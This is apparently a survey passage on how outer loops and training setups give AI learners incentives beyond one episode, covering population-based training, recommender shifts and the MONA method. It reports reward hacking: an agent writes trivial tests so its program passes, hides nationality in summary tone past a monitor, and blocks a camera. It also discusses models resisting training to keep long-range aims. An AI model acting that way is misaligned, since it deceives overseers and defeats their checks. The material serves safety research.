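Most of these experiments used population-based training (PBT) as the outer loop, a method Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*. PBT tunes hyperparameters, the settings that ordinary training doesn't learn, such as the learning rate.

PBT trains several learners in parallel, each with its own parameters and hyperparameters. Every T steps, it ranks them by a score called fitness. In a common version, each learner in the bottom 20% receives a copy of the parameters and hyperparameters of a random learner from the top 20%. PBT also perturbs the copied hyperparameters, for instance multiplying each by 0.8 or 1.2.

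The fitness measure doesn't have to match the inner loop's objective. Jaderberg and colleagues trained translation models by gradient descent but selected them by BLEU, a standard score of translation quality that gradient descent usually can't optimize directly. They selected game-playing agents by their average reward over the last 10 episodes.

According to Krueger and colleagues, PBT has more control than most outer loops because it copies parameters as well as hyperparameters, so it can select a behaviour directly, and because it makes many selections in one training run. In their tests, PBT tuned the learning rate, and fitness was the reward (or the negative loss) on the last step of each interval.

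### Why selection favours earlier investment

Suppose five learners play separate copies of the test game with fixed policies and no inner loop. Four always defect and one always cooperates. All five start just after a defection, and T is 2. The cooperator earns −1 and then 0, while the defectors earn −1/2 twice. Fitness counts only the last step, so the cooperator ranks first and PBT copies it over one of the defectors. PBT replaces another defector after each interval, so all five learners cooperate after four selections.

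The cooperator ranks first because its earlier action improved the step on which PBT scored it. No update credited that action with the later reward, but PBT copied the whole learner, including its tendency to cooperate.

Selection also works on policies that are partly random, although a single reward is a noisy score. If one learner cooperates 90% of the time and another 10%, the more cooperative one has the higher reward on a given step with probability 0.81, and the less cooperative one does with probability 0.16. In the supervised test, holding the lever just above 0.5 lowers the total loss per step, so selection on the latest loss favours the learner that manipulates its data.

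The inner loop, by contrast, reduces cooperation. At a learning rate of 1, REINFORCE's average update takes a learner from 90% cooperation to 50% in about 27 steps. PBT makes about 27 selections in that time if T is 1, and none if T is 100. Lower learning rates slow the decline, and because PBT copies learning rates along with parameters, it should also tend to spread these lower rates.

### Larger populations and shorter intervals

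Krueger and colleagues ran the test game with 10, 100 and 1,000 learners and several values of the interval T. Larger populations and shorter intervals both produced more failures, and PBT produced cooperation only when the population was large enough and the interval was short. Large populations often failed the supervised test as well.

They had expected both effects. Shorter intervals give the outer loop more chances to influence the population, and larger populations are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner that PBT can copy. With parameters drawn from a standard normal distribution, about 1.4% of learners start out cooperating more than 90% of the time. A population of 10 has a 13% chance of containing at least one of them, a population of 100 has a 76% chance, and a population of 1,000 contains about 14 on average.

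### Failure when T is 1

Krueger and colleagues observed cooperation even at T = 1, where PBT scores each learner after every step, on that step's reward alone. This suggests that scoring learners over more steps than the inner loop does is not the only reason PBT rewards cooperation.

They explain this with five learners that all cooperate and earn 0. One of them, A, switches to defection and earns 1/2, so PBT copies it over another learner, B. On the next step, B defects in a game where the previous action was to cooperate and earns 1/2, while A defects after its own defection and earns −1/2. PBT now copies B over A, which changes nothing because both defect.

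Under these payoffs, defection then dies out, although Krueger and colleagues write that the cycle repeats. On the third step, A and B both earn −1/2 while the three cooperators earn 0, so PBT starts to replace defectors with cooperators. After six steps, all five cooperate again. Defection spreads for only one step, while the defectors still benefit from earlier cooperation.

In the reverse case, a lone cooperator among four defectors earns −1 on its first step, and at T = 1 PBT replaces it immediately. So with fixed policies, selection at every step can preserve cooperation that is already common but can't spread it from a single learner.

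The cause at T = 1 is a correlation between a learner's policy and its hidden state. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so it is more likely to be in the good state. PBT compares learners in different states and treats the whole difference in reward as a difference in quality. Q-learning has a similar problem when it averages over both good and bad periods.

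Krueger and colleagues tested the two explanations, a longer horizon and this correlation, using a different algorithm for each. Q-learning at γ = 0 has only the correlation, and it sometimes failed. To test the longer horizon, they replaced PBT with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to maximize the total reward over the last T steps. This version failed only when T was above 1.

This fits the earlier result for policy gradient on sequences of several steps. If the outer loop multiplies the total reward by the scores of all T actions, earlier actions get credit for later rewards. The expected push towards cooperation is then negative at T = 1, zero at T = 2 and positive for T ≥ 3.

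### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping. It runs as many copies of the environment as there are learners and moves every learner to the next copy after each step. Each copy keeps its state, so a learner that cooperates improves the next reward of whichever learner takes its place, and thereby raises a rival's fitness relative to its own.

The table shows the effect in the five-learner example at T = 1, following both versions from the step where one cooperator switches to defection. The figures are calculated from the payoffs and are not taken from the paper.

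| Learners defecting on step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Without swapping** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **With swapping** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

With swapping, defectors keep moving into copies that cooperators have just left, and some cooperators end up in copies left by defectors. These cooperators earn −1, and PBT replaces them.

In the experiments, swapping reduced cooperation and its supervised counterpart to nearly the levels seen without an outer loop, except in small populations with short intervals. With 10 learners and T = 1, learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Chance may partly explain this. Replacing 2 of the 10 learners after every step soon fills the population with near-copies of one learner, which may happen to be a cooperative one with a low learning rate.

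The method depends on the copies not influencing one another. There should also be more copies than steps in an interval, so that no learner returns to a copy before the next selection. The number of copies matters little in the test game, where the benefit of cooperating lasts one step. If a benefit lasted weeks, a learner that returned before the next selection could still collect it.

### A simulated news site

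To test whether the same thing could happen in a less artificial setting, Krueger and colleagues simulated a news recommender with 10 types of reader and 10 types of article. At each step, a reader arrives, a small neural network chooses which type of article to put at the top of the page, and the reader clicks on an article. Readers of that type then become more or less likely to return, depending on their interest in the top article, and their interest in its topic always grows. The network learns by gradient descent to predict clicks, so it has no inner-loop incentive to change its readers.

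They trained 20 of these networks with and without PBT, using the same random seeds, and repeated the experiment 20 times. PBT selected on accuracy every 10 steps and copied networks without changing hyperparameters. With PBT, accuracy rose faster, and the site's audience and its interests shifted faster. Interests also changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, a single type of reader typically made up almost the whole audience.

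A more accurate recommender might change its readers more just because it is more accurate, so Krueger and colleagues also compared networks at equal accuracy. PBT was associated with larger shifts than ordinary training only above 60% accuracy, and with smaller shifts below that. They conclude that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive that PBT reveals.

This comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't isolate the cause, because accuracy partly results from the shifts. Clicks are easier to predict once one type of reader dominates. A stronger test would score every network on a new set of readers whom no network had influenced. If the extra shift then disappeared, selection on influenced readers must have produced it.

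The simulation was built to let recommendations change readers, so it can't show how often this happens on real sites. The results also held only when reader types started out about equally common and the audience changed faster than individual interests.

Context swapping didn't noticeably reduce the shifts under PBT, and without PBT it mainly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues think it doesn't suit this environment because the audiences in different copies become less alike, so the best recommendations differ between copies. In the test game, by contrast, defection is the right choice in every copy, so moving between copies doesn't hurt a learner.

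### Evolution strategies and hyperparameter search

Any outer loop that scores candidates on episodes they have influenced can favour a candidate for having made its own episodes easier.

An evolution strategy trains a model by making many slightly altered copies of its parameters, scoring them and moving the parameters towards the better copies. If each copy plays n steps of its own test game and is scored on total reward, a small increase in its probability of cooperating changes its expected score at a rate of n/2 − 1. Training therefore makes defection more likely when n is 1 and cooperation more likely when n is 3 or more.

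If the copies instead take turns in a single game, one step each and in random order, the method favours defection again, as it does with context swapping. Each copy starts from the state that the previous one left, so its cooperation benefits only the next copy. Ofer's 2019 suggestion that evolutionary algorithms optimize across episodes is therefore true only of those that let a candidate benefit from its own actions.

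Hyperparameter search can select settings that preserve a cooperative policy, though it can't copy one. Suppose a designer runs REINFORCE on the test game for 100 steps from 50% cooperation, once with a learning rate of 1 and once with 0.01. Under the average update, the higher rate reduces cooperation to about 2%, for an expected reward of −0.49, and the lower rate reduces it to about 47%, for −0.27. A search that selects for reward will choose the lower rate, even though that learner has barely begun to learn the correct answer.

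The search can also undo the designer's choice directly if it tunes settings that control the horizon. In the test game, it would select a discount factor above 1/2 over 0, because only the higher value makes the inner loop cooperate.

Jaderberg and colleagues let PBT tune several settings, including the number of steps over which an agent with memory calculates its policy gradient. In a maze where the agent had to remember the location of a goal, PBT gradually increased that number, and the agent reached superhuman performance. Lengthening the horizon within episodes was desirable in that task, but a designer who limits it for safety would need to keep that setting out of the search.

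Some recent outer loops choose learning algorithms or training strategies, not just a few numbers. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) found that language models can discover effective learning algorithms in few trials if they start from a good one. *LLMZero* (2026) uses language-model agents to search for strategies for the reinforcement learning stage of language-model training. Since Q-learning and policy gradient can behave differently under the same objective, a search over algorithms could replace an update that keeps the objective confined to one episode with one that doesn't. The designer of the search would have to check the chosen algorithm again, even if the reward had not changed.

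### Checkpoints and engineers' choices

Developers also save versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and choose one by its results. If they use a fixed set of test questions, the choice doesn't favour manipulation of later data, because a checkpoint can't make its own questions easier. Choosing by results on a live news site might favour it. If each checkpoint serves its own group of readers for a month and the developers compare clicks in the last week, its recommendations will already have influenced those readers for three weeks. Scoring only each reader's first visit would avoid most of this, but it would also miss improvements that take longer to appear.

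Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) used the safer arrangement in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*. They trained groups of eight language models on puzzles, mathematics, programming and tasks with simulated apps, using rewards from automatic checks. The outer loop could replace weak models with copies of stronger ones and change their settings, including the reinforcement learning objective. The groups outperformed eight independent learners with the same computing budget on all four benchmarks.

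For these decisions, Xu and colleagues scored the models on a validation set kept separate from the training tasks. The puzzle benchmark, for example, had 161,213 training puzzles and 229 validation puzzles. A model's answers in training couldn't change the validation puzzles, so selection could favour models that generalized well but not models that had made the validation set easier. For one set of app tasks, they also kept the simulated users' data separate between training and validation. The protection would be weaker if an app kept files or messages from one scored task to the next, because a model could then benefit from what it had left behind.

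Engineers act as an outer loop when they adjust a training setup and keep the changes that improve results. Xu and colleagues did this before their main experiments, tuning the initial settings by hand over successive trial runs. *Non-myopia stories* argues that such tuning can select for models that care about later episodes, just as formal meta-learning can. In both cases, this depends on whether the results being tuned for include a model's effects on later episodes. Tuning against fixed tests doesn't reward a model for changing its users, but tuning against next month's engagement may.

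### Whether the selection is strong enough

*Non-myopia stories* also raises the objection that engineers compare few candidates, so their choices may carry too little information to produce a far-sighted model. Picking the best of eight runs conveys at most three bits, enough to settle three yes-or-no questions. Whether to cooperate in the test game is one such question, but a plan to change readers' tastes over several months would require far more information. Selection also can't favour such a plan until some candidate already carries out part of it.

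The experiments partly support this objection. PBT needed fairly large populations to produce cooperation in the test game, whereas Xu and colleagues used eight learners. They also describe PBT as little used in the later stages of language-model training. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) describes PBT itself as greedy, because it favours settings that help soon even if they lower performance later in training. PBT may therefore replace a learner that gives up reward for a benefit arriving after the next selection.

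But an outer loop can cause harm without producing a complex plan. In the news simulation, larger shifts appeared with a population of only 20 networks, none of which needed to plan anything. In the learning-rate example, one comparison between two runs is enough to keep the more cooperative learner. Small choices can also add up when a company repeatedly retrains a model, always starting from the version that did best with its existing users. *Non-myopia stories* leaves open whether such tuning is strong enough in practice and suggests studying it empirically. One way would be to tune two sets of recommenders for equally long, one on users they had influenced and the other on fresh users, and compare how much each set changes a new audience.

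## Language-model training and the behaviour of the trained model

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token of existing text. Its predictions do not change that text, but losses on later tokens still train earlier activations unless a programmer blocks those gradients. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewards the model for responses that people prefer or that pass an automatic check. Here the model's outputs can affect what happens next, so whether the objective stays within one episode depends on how developers assign the reward.

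### Which outputs get credit for a reward

If the model receives a prompt, writes a response and gets one reward for it, training is a contextual bandit problem in which the prompt is the context and the whole response is the action. Developers typically solve it with a policy gradient method related to REINFORCE. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the gradient of its log-probability is the sum of the gradients for each token, and the reward multiplies all of them. The first token therefore gets credit for what it makes possible later in the response, but no response gets credit for the reward of the next one.

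Other ways of assigning the reward give earlier outputs credit over different spans.

| Training method | What an output gets credit for |
|---|---|
| One reward per response | The rest of the response |
| One reward at the end of a task with many turns | All later turns |
| A reward for every step, added up | All later steps |
| A reward for every step, each optimized alone | The rest of the same step |

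A developer who reports using "process supervision" could mean either of two methods. David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, told Filan, the host of a podcast on AI safety research, that some people once used the term for optimizing each step on its own. It now usually means rewarding individual steps but still optimizing the sum of the rewards.

Many developers also normalize rewards within a group, as in group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several responses to one prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose eight copies of a model each play one step of the test game from the same state, and four cooperate. The state adds the same amount to all eight rewards, so subtracting the average removes it. Each defector then gets +1 and each cooperator −1. These values would be the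 same if cooperating reduced the reward by 0.01 instead of 0.5. Without noise in the rewards, normalization therefore discourages manipulation equally strongly whether it sacrifices a little reward or a lot, whereas EXP3's regret bound allows much more manipulation when the sacrifice is small.

This protection fails if the responses can affect one another. Suppose the eight copies work one after another on the same database, and the first can take an action that lowers its own reward by c and each of the other seven rewards by d. The group's average falls as well, so the first copy's reward relative to the average changes by

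(7/8) × (d − c)

If d is larger than c, the update favours sabotage, because the average now includes rewards that the action has changed. Developers therefore need to check that parallel runs are isolated.

A model can also influence later episodes through persistent memory, such as a file of notes that it can read in later tasks. If each task's reward multiplies only the scores from that task, the model gets no credit for writing a note that helps with the next one. It does get credit if developers join several tasks into one sequence and reward the total. Choosing between checkpoints can also favour such notes.

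A model with memory can also reproduce Q-learning's averaging error without any change to its parameters. It might record the reward for each action and then pick the action with the higher average. Given the 2,000 logged steps used earlier, it would cooperate. Further policy gradient training on the game would work against this behaviour, but a deployed model with fixed parameters would keep it.

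### MONA: one step at a time, with an overseer's approval

Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns high reward through a plan that needs at least two steps and that its designers wouldn't want. MONA splits every run into single-step episodes before the policy gradient update, so no step gets credit for a later step's reward.

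An agent trained only on immediate reward might be useless for long tasks. MONA therefore adds an overseer's approval to the reward for each step:

reward for a step = immediate reward + approval

The approval is the overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must make that judgement without observing what the action leads to.

Lindner told Filan that ordinary training from human feedback is "kind of MONA already" because it typically optimizes one response at a time. For an agent that works on a research task for a day, he suggested judging its approach after an hour instead of waiting for the final result.

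Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In the main comparisons, both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps.

In the first environment, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how well they covered the problem. The tests' score counted a tenth as much as the program's, so ordinary training rewarded writing worse tests if they were easier for the program to pass. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent answered a sorting problem by writing the same test ten times, with an already sorted list, and a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent's program used Python's sorting function. Across ten random seeds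 per method, MONA received less training reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

In the second environment, the model summarized a loan application and then accepted or rejected it based only on the summary. A monitor penalized summaries that revealed the applicant's nationality. In the invented data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned +1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average a reward of at most 0.4.

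The ordinary agent exceeded that limit while almost never triggering the monitor. Its summaries described the same finances more favourably for some nationalities than for others, and changing only the nationality on an application greatly reduced its score. The MONA agent came close to 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them. The ordinary agent still encoded nationality in the tone of its summaries, so the penalty didn't cause the encoding. They think the original model already avoided mentioning nationality.

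The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but an agent that first blocks the camera can push in two boxes and collect twice the reward. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) calculated the final rates for neural-network agents from the data Farquhar and colleagues released, and trained new agents with different kinds of approval.

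| | Blocks the camera to score twice | Does the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary training (released data)** | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| **MONA with ideal approval (released data)** | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| **MONA with learned approval (Heath's best run)** | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The upper two rows confirm the contents of the released data but don't replicate the training. For the last row, Heath replaced the ideal approval with two simple classifiers that estimated the chances of intended behaviour and of hacking. The runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most configurations used a single random seed. As Heath points out, an agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to hack it, so the 0% is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

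### How much of the result comes from myopia

MONA removes the reward for writing easy tests but doesn't penalize them. Filan asked why the MONA agent didn't write trivial tests, since a trivial test can be correct. Lindner answered that the scoring model probably gave comprehensive tests higher scores, even though its instructions mentioned only correctness, and that the agent had no initial tendency to write trivial ones. If so, the good tests depended partly on the scoring model and on the agent's earlier training.

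The loan task has a similar gap. A confined update can prevent the agent from learning to plant a signal, but the agent can still learn to read one. Summaries might contain accidental traces of nationality, and MONA would reward the agent for using them in the decision step. Lindner guessed that the training wasn't strong enough for the agent to find such traces.

Farquhar and colleagues also ran an experiment that better isolates the effect of the update. They started a Camera Dropbox agent from a policy that always blocked the camera, and MONA trained this behaviour away in about as many steps as it took to teach the intended behaviour from scratch. Because the agent was already blocking the camera when training began, MONA can't have succeeded merely by steering exploration away from that hack.

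Ordinary training doesn't always exploit links between steps either. Farquhar and colleagues also built a series of auctions in which they expected two agents with ordinary training to learn to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of coordinating but went back to bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA. Farquhar and colleagues suspect problems with the training setup and call the result inconclusive.

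Even when MONA works, the trained model earns less observed reward, almost by definition, and can't learn a plan whose value the overseer doesn't see. The standard example is move 37 in the second game between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake but turned out to be brilliant. Filan doubts the example because experts took the move seriously once they saw it. He suggested measuring this limitation by training a Go program on a strong amateur's judgements and seeing how far it surpasses that amateur.

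The overseer also has to choose the length of a step. A longer step gives the agent more freedom, including to hack the reward within that step. In the programming task, for example, a step could run to 4,096 tokens, all of which shared credit for the step's reward, and some agents wrote programs that recognized each test and returned the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025, which they thought developers could still monitor and correct by other means.

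### Approval that predicts consequences

An overseer has to think about the future to judge whether an action will be useful, and this can bring back the incentive that MONA removes. Suppose the overseer in the test game adds to each reward g times the reward it predicts for the next step. Cooperating raises the prediction by 1, so the expected update is

(g − 1/2)p(1 − p)

This is the same as with a critic that carries later reward across an episode boundary. If g is above 1/2, the agent learns to cooperate, although no later reward enters the update. It would do so even if the overseer were wrong and cooperating had no later benefit.

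Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the future reward that the best long-range policy would expect, MONA finds a policy that maximizes total reward. They present this as evidence that MONA can perform well with good approval. But if the way to maximize total reward is a multi-step hack, MONA will learn the hack with that approval.

Their loan experiment shows how easily this can happen. In one version, they passed each summary to a frozen copy of the model and used the reward for the copy's decision as the approval. The agent never received credit for its own later decisions, yet it learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries because the frozen copy responded to that tone.

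The danger depends on whether the overseer approves of how an outcome is reached or only of the outcome itself. Farquhar and colleagues consider approval safest when overseers ask whether an action would help them finish the task themselves. Asking how useful the action would be if the agent continued is less restrictive and still fairly safe. A prediction market is riskier, because traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why the forecast was high. The riskiest option is to wait for the real outcome and base approval on it, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

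In Filan's analysis, approval fails when overseers foresee that an action will lead to high reward but don't foresee the objectionable method. They would have no such reason to approve it if they didn't foresee the reward, and they would reject it if they also foresaw the method. Lindner thinks people rarely foresee only the reward unless they use something like a prediction market. Filan suggested a more ordinary case, in which the agent hands the task to a company or a computer program and the overseer can predict that the goal will be met but not how.

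### Does a confined update produce a confined model?

The update determines which behaviour training reinforces, but different aims can produce the same behaviour. In the 2019 discussion, Wei Dai argued that gradient descent should still make models short-sighted. Some of a model's parameters presumably control how far ahead it plans. If planning for later episodes raises the loss in the current one, gradient descent can reduce the loss by shortening the planning horizon, and should continue until the model is fully myopic.

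Hubinger disagreed. Ordinary reinforcement learning applies a discount factor between steps within an episode but has none between episodes, and it treats the end of each episode as final. A model that has learned to care about later steps might apply the same discounting beyond the episode, especially in the real world, where episodes have no clean boundary. Models with aims that extend beyond the episode may also be simpler, or easier for training to find. Wei Dai was thinking mainly of supervised learning, where an episode may be a single prediction and there is no discounting within it to extend.

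In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith argues that the dispute depends on whether a long-range aim ever worsens the model's performance during training. If it never does, training doesn't favour that aim but can't remove it either.

A simple calculation, which comes from none of the three, shows how far Wei Dai's argument applies. Suppose a model values the next episode's reward at a fraction h of the current episode's, and nearly always picks the action it values more. In the test game, it values cooperating h − 1/2 more than defecting. At h = 0.8 it cooperates and loses immediate reward, so training pushes h down. Once h is well below 1/2, the model nearly always defects, as it would at h = 0, so training barely lowers h any further.

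A model left at h = 0.3 would pass the test game. In the 10-for-1 dilemma, however, it would value giving at 10 × 0.3 = 3 and taking at 1, so it would give. Training on that dilemma would push h below 0.1, but the model could still give if a trade offered more than 10 for 1.

The horizon therefore shrinks only as far as the trades in training require. If developers isolate the episodes completely, no such trades occur and training puts no pressure on h. Isolation keeps later reward out of the update, but it also removes the situations in which training could penalize a long-range aim.

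Even the right trades might not help with a model that understands its training. Such a model could defect to protect its long-range aim, because it expects training to change it if it cooperates. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge a related risk, that an agent trained with MONA could use a single step to commit its future selves to its own goals. The training gives the agent no incentive to do this, but might still favour agents that would.

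The three positions predict different results when a trained model meets a new opportunity to give up reward now for reward later.

| Position | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| **Wei Dai** | The longer the training, the less often the model accepts, even in unfamiliar situations |
| **Hubinger** | Many models accept, especially after training on long tasks that reward planning |
| **Carlsmith** | The model refuses the kinds of trade that cost it reward in training, but may accept others |

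An experimenter could test these predictions by training copies of one model with confined updates, some on isolated episodes and others on episodes that offer such trades. If only the copies trained with trades refuse new ones, the trades matter more than the form of the update. If both groups refuse and the original model accepted, the result would support Wei Dai's prediction.

### Giving the test game to a language model

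One of the test game's designers has discussed using it on pretrained language models. However, the game tests learning algorithms, which receive the reward as part of their update. A finished model receives no such reward, so the experimenter has to convey the goal another way.

Stating the payoffs in the prompt mainly tests whether the model follows the instruction to maximize the current reward. Showing the model a log of past moves and rewards tests how it learns from examples, and the model may make the same averaging error as Q-learning. Training the model further on the game's rewards tests the training algorithm again.

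The results are hard to interpret mainly because the model may be imitating people. Pretraining text includes a great deal about the prisoner's dilemma and about people who plan ahead. If the model cooperates, it may be continuing the text as such a person would, without having a stable aim. Imitated planning can still do harm if the model acts on it, but it may disappear when the prompt describes a different character.

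One suggested remedy is to set the game in an invented language or another situation far from the training data. Another is to look for behaviour that persists across an unusually wide range of prompts. Reversing the later benefit, so that cooperating lowers the next reward, would also help, because a planner would stop cooperating while a model that merely repeats the familiar advice to cooperate would continue. But a good imitation of a planner would stop too, so this control can't distinguish it from a real planner. Comparing copies of the same model before and after a particular kind of training is more informative, because both copies start with the same tendency to imitate.

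Cooperation also doesn't prove that a model cares about later episodes. In another version of the button game from *Open Problems with Myopia*, pressing the button gives the agent a reward of 1 now and takes 10 from every agent after step 1,000. An agent that cares only about its own reward but doesn't know which step it is on won't press the button if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is past step 1,000. To rule out this explanation, an experimenter would have to tell the model where it is in the sequence and make sure it believes this.

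Researchers who study reward-seeking, in which a model pursues whatever it thinks its training rewards, also need to control what the model believes. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* argues that behavioural tests have to give the model false beliefs about its situation, for example about what graders reward. One method is to train the model on synthetic documents that describe the supposed situation. Editing the model's written reasoning takes fewer resources, but it wouldn't work if the model does the relevant reasoning without writing it down.

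No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run the test game on a language model. MONA's two-step tasks, which test training methods, come close, as do Højmark and colleagues' experiments, which test a model's aims by instilling contrasting beliefs to measure reward-seeking. Their approach could be adapted to the game by teaching one copy of a model that graders count only the current response and another that they also count the next one. If only the second copy cooperated, the model would probably be pursuing whatever it believed the graders rewarded. If both cooperated, their beliefs about which responses count would not explain the behaviour, and the experimenter would still have to determine whether it came from a long-range aim or from imitation.
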